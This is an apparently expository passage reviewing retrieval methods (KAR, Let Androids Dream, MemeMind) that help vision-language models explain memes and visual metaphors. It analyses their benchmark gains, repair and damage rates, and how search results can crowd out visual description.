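Outside an experiment, nobody hands the model a correct note. The system has to decide what to look up, which is difficult when it doesn't recognise what it has been shown. Wang and colleagues designed a method called KAR (Knowledge-Aware Retrieval) to help with this, and tested it on MemeBench. It has four stages:

1. *Extract clues.* The VLM copies any text in the meme, writes a short phrase about how it looks, guesses which characters or works it shows, and suggests web searches. It also rates its confidence in each guess.
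2. *Match entities.* The system compares these clues with CultureBase, a collection of about 5,000 records from a Chinese anime encyclopedia and the website Know Your Meme. A record contains a character's name, aliases, source, appearance and typical use in memes.
3. *Search.* The system turns each matching record into a web search with the name, the source and the words "meme origin". It adds the model's own suggestions, up to a total of five searches.
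4. *Explain.* The VLM receives the original image with the search results and writes its explanation.

To match entities, the system converts the clues and the records into vectors and measures their similarity:

score of an entity = highest similarity between its record and any of the clues

It keeps up to five entities that score at least 0.5 and ignores names that the model guessed with low confidence. Because one good clue is enough, a description of glowing feet could lead it to the ninja technique in *Naruto* even if the model didn't know the technique's name.

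With KAR, the model that had misread the meme about Zhou Yu's funeral identified both Zhuge Liang and the staged weeping, and its answer passed all four parts of the checklist.

### Results on four models

Wang and colleagues compared KAR with three other conditions. The *plain* prompt is the standard MemeBench one, the second condition asks for chain-of-thought, and the third uses generic web search, which works like KAR but without CultureBase. Both search methods had the same limit of five searches per meme. The table shows how many explanations passed the whole checklist:

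| | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Generic search | KAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 60.4% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 14.5% | 11.4% | 17.7% | 19.7% |

Chain-of-thought prompting didn't help any of the models much and made Qwen worse. But this is a weak test of reasoning, because the plain prompt already includes an instruction to analyze step by step.

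KAR did best every time, beating generic search by 2.0 to 3.7 points, which suggests that knowing whom or what to search for matters. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that named the entities was 6.4 points higher with KAR than with the plain prompt, and 3.9 points higher with generic search.

### Repairs and damage

These totals hide many changes in both directions. Wang and colleagues calculated a *repair rate*, the share of wrong answers that became right, and a *damage rate*, the share of right answers that became wrong. Both compare each condition with the plain prompt. In this table, the repair rate comes first:

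| | Chain-of-thought | Generic search | KAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% / 10.5% | 21.7% / 13.8% | 26.5% / 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.4% / 16.8% | 17.6% / 17.7% | 21.2% / 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7% / 17.7% | 17.1% / 18.1% | 20.6% / 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 1.4% / 29.7% | 8.0% / 25.3% | 9.2% / 18.1% |

The two rates apply to different numbers of answers, so the overall change depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

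change = share wrong × repair rate − share right × damage rate

With KAR, Gemini corrected 26.5% of the answers it had gotten wrong (39.7% of the total) but got 11.5% of its previously right answers (60.3% of the total) wrong, for a net gain of 3.6 points. Qwen spoiled a larger share of its right answers than it corrected of its wrong ones, but it still gained 5.2 points because it had so few right answers to begin with.

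KAR repaired 26.5% of Gemini's wrong answers, but not all of those repairs came from facts the search found. Chain-of-thought supplies no new facts and still repaired 16.3%, so the 10-point difference is a better estimate of what searching added. Some changes happen by chance, because models that generate text with some randomness will fix and break some answers whenever they try again. Running the plain prompt twice would show how many.

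### When search results crowd out the picture

With both search methods, all four models named more entities and gave more background, but described the pictures less completely. Based on the cases they inspected, Wang and colleagues suspect "evidence crowding", in which retrieved text displaces visual details. They didn't test this directly.

Other research makes it plausible. *When Language Overrules* (2025) reports that an index of how strongly attention favours text over images rose from 2.3 in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 33.1 in the late ones. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) cites earlier studies showing that VLMs relied on text even when it conflicted with the picture, and that models used retrieved material less well when more of it was irrelevant. Five searches about a meme can easily return pages of irrelevant text.

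Another, simpler explanation is that a model may recognize a hat or part of the caption but leave it out because most of its answer is about the search results. MemeBench would still fail that answer on Visual.

The scores show that crowding can't explain all of the losses. This table gives the change in the Visual score relative to the plain prompt, in percentage points:

| | Chain-of-thought | Generic search | KAR |
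|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −2.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | −2.9 | −6.8 | −9.0 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi, chain-of-thought lowered the score more than KAR did, although it added no search results. The plain prompt asks for a detailed description of the picture and its text, while the chain-of-thought prompt only asks the model to start by describing what it sees. This difference may explain the small losses. The case for crowding by search results is much stronger for Qwen and Gemini, whose descriptions worsened most when they had those results.

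*Words or Vision* (2025) tests how much models rely on text by pairing pictures with accurate or deliberately wrong descriptions. A similar experiment could test crowding by giving a model irrelevant search results of the same length as the real ones. If its descriptions got worse by as much as they do with the real results, the amount of text would be the cause.

### What a small gain from search means

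KAR improved Gemini's score by only 3.6 points. It would be wrong to conclude that missing knowledge hardly matters to Gemini, because the search may not have found what was missing. Ignoring repairs that happen by chance, the repair rate is a product:

repair rate = P(search finds the fact) × P(model explains the meme once it has the fact)

KAR repaired 26.5% of Gemini's wrong answers. If the search had found the missing fact for 30% of them, Gemini would have used it successfully in 88% of those cases, and the main problem would be the search. If the search had found it for 90%, Gemini would have used it successfully in only 29% of those cases, and the main problem would be inference. Checking how many of the retrieved pages contained the facts on the checklist would show which scenario is closer to the truth.

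KAR raised Gemini's Knowledge score by 4.1 points to 73.8%, still well below people's, so either the search often missed the right facts or Gemini failed to pick them out. Correct help from GPT-5 had a much larger effect on PopVQA questions, though some of it contained the answer.

### Searching in rounds

KAR bases its searches on the names of characters and works, which is less useful for an image such as a poster about loneliness, where the viewer needs to know a convention or an idea. *Let Androids Dream*, Zhang and Niu's method for visual metaphors, instead bases its searches on combinations of elements.

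After describing the picture and picking out keywords, the model writes five questions about what combinations of the keywords might mean. It rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that it can answer each question from memory, and normally searches the web for those that score 3 or less. To search, it breaks the question into smaller ones, reads web pages to answer them, and uses those answers to decide what to ask next, until it can answer the original question. It then ranks the five answers by their relevance to the picture's implied meaning, summarizes the top three, and uses the summary to interpret the picture.

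Zhang and Niu tested the method on 50 English and 50 Chinese images from II-Bench and CII-Bench. GPT-4o marked the free-form answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| | Multiple choice: English | Multiple choice: Chinese | Free-form: English | Free-form: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44% | 42% | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| With description and keywords | 68% | 44% | 3.84 | 3.58 |
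| With those and ordinary web search | 72% | 48% | 3.62 | 3.34 |
| Full method | 74% | 52% | 4.02 | 3.66 |

Ordinary web search helped the model choose the right option in multiple-choice questions but worsened the explanations it wrote itself. Facts about an object in the picture can help rule out some wrong options without showing how the parts of the picture fit together. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how much search helps a model understand an image.

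The full method did better than ordinary search on all four measures, but the differences are small, amounting to one or two images on the multiple-choice questions. The differences in the free-form scores are also less certain than they look, because Zhang and Niu checked only whether the judge's scores were within one point of human scores.

They also tried to separate facts that a model has but doesn't use from facts that it lacks. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer all five of its questions from memory, then let it use the web for those it was unsure about:

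| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| With description and keywords | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| With answers from memory | 56.7% | 44.7% |
| With web search where needed | 64% | 46% |

On the English images, information from the web added 7.3 points, compared with only 2.0 from the model's own memory. This suggests that Qwen lacked some of the facts, and that generating better questions was not enough. But the 7.3-point gain amounts to fewer than four images, and the last row comes from a single run.

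On the full benchmarks, the whole method raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 63.5% to 81.2% on II-Bench and from 35.6% to 53.8% on CII-Bench. The benchmarks have about 2,200 questions in total, so these gains are not due to chance. But Zhang and Niu didn't test the stages separately at this scale, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from new facts.

The method also carries forward any mistakes in the model's first description. Suppose a cartoon about railway closures shows a patient with a train ticket in their pocket. If the description leaves out the ticket, the model will probably ask about surgery, and its searches may return accurate facts that have nothing to do with the cartoon.

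### Learning how to search

MemeMind, the follow-up to MemeBench by Yang and colleagues, tests how much search quality matters. Its benchmark, MemeX, has 1,000 memes about anime, comics, games and similar subjects, many with references so obscure that a model has to look them up. All the methods compared can search for text and images and crop parts of the picture. They differ only in the instructions the model receives.

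MemeMind writes these instructions using 100 practice memes. The model tries each meme eight times. If every attempt fails, the system uses the correct explanation to work out which searches could have found the evidence, runs them, and keeps the example only if the results support the explanation. A language model then turns the successful examples into general advice on searching. At test time, the VLM receives this advice but not the practice memes' answers, and its weights don't change.

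GPT-5 marked the explanations out of 15, with equal credit for recognising the characters, understanding the story and understanding the meme. These are the results for the non-English memes, most of which are Chinese:

| | Standard instructions | Best earlier method | MemeMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.92 | 7.01 | 8.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.68 | 8.62 | 9.32 |

With the same weights and tools, the smaller model more than doubled its score and beat the larger model with standard instructions. A poor result with search therefore doesn't prove that the facts were unavailable or that the model couldn't have used them.

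Better searching may not account for the whole gain. The advice also covers how to interpret a meme, and the judge in the practice rounds scored the same three things as the test, so the model may have learned what a high-scoring answer contains. There was no condition without search, so the scores don't show how much searching itself helped.

One of the test memes shows how the advice changed the model's searches. The meme is titled "If you had superpowers" and has one picture for each of the first three days. Superman represents the first day. Homelander, the corrupt superhero in the television series *The Boys*, represents the second, and Cao Shaolin, who kills on a whim in the 2016 film *Call of Heroes*, represents the third. The joke is how quickly power would turn a hero into a monster.

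With the standard instructions, the model recognised Superman but guessed from their faces that the other two were the actors Tom Welling and Andy Lau. An image search contradicted both guesses and linked the third picture to a Chinese catchphrase, "I don't eat beef". The model didn't follow up on the catchphrase and instead searched for memes about superpowers in general. It concluded that the joke was about people using their powers for trivial or mischievous purposes.

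With MemeMind's advice, the model searched for each picture separately and waited for evidence before naming anyone. It confirmed that one picture showed Homelander, then searched for the exact catchphrase, which led it to Cao Shaolin and the film. Its explanation described the progression from idealism to corruption to senseless violence.

The first attempt failed because the model found the decisive clue but didn't pursue it. Neither attempt shows whether the model could have explained the meme if it had been told who the three characters were. Adding that condition to MemeX would show how many of the remaining errors come from searching and how many from inference.
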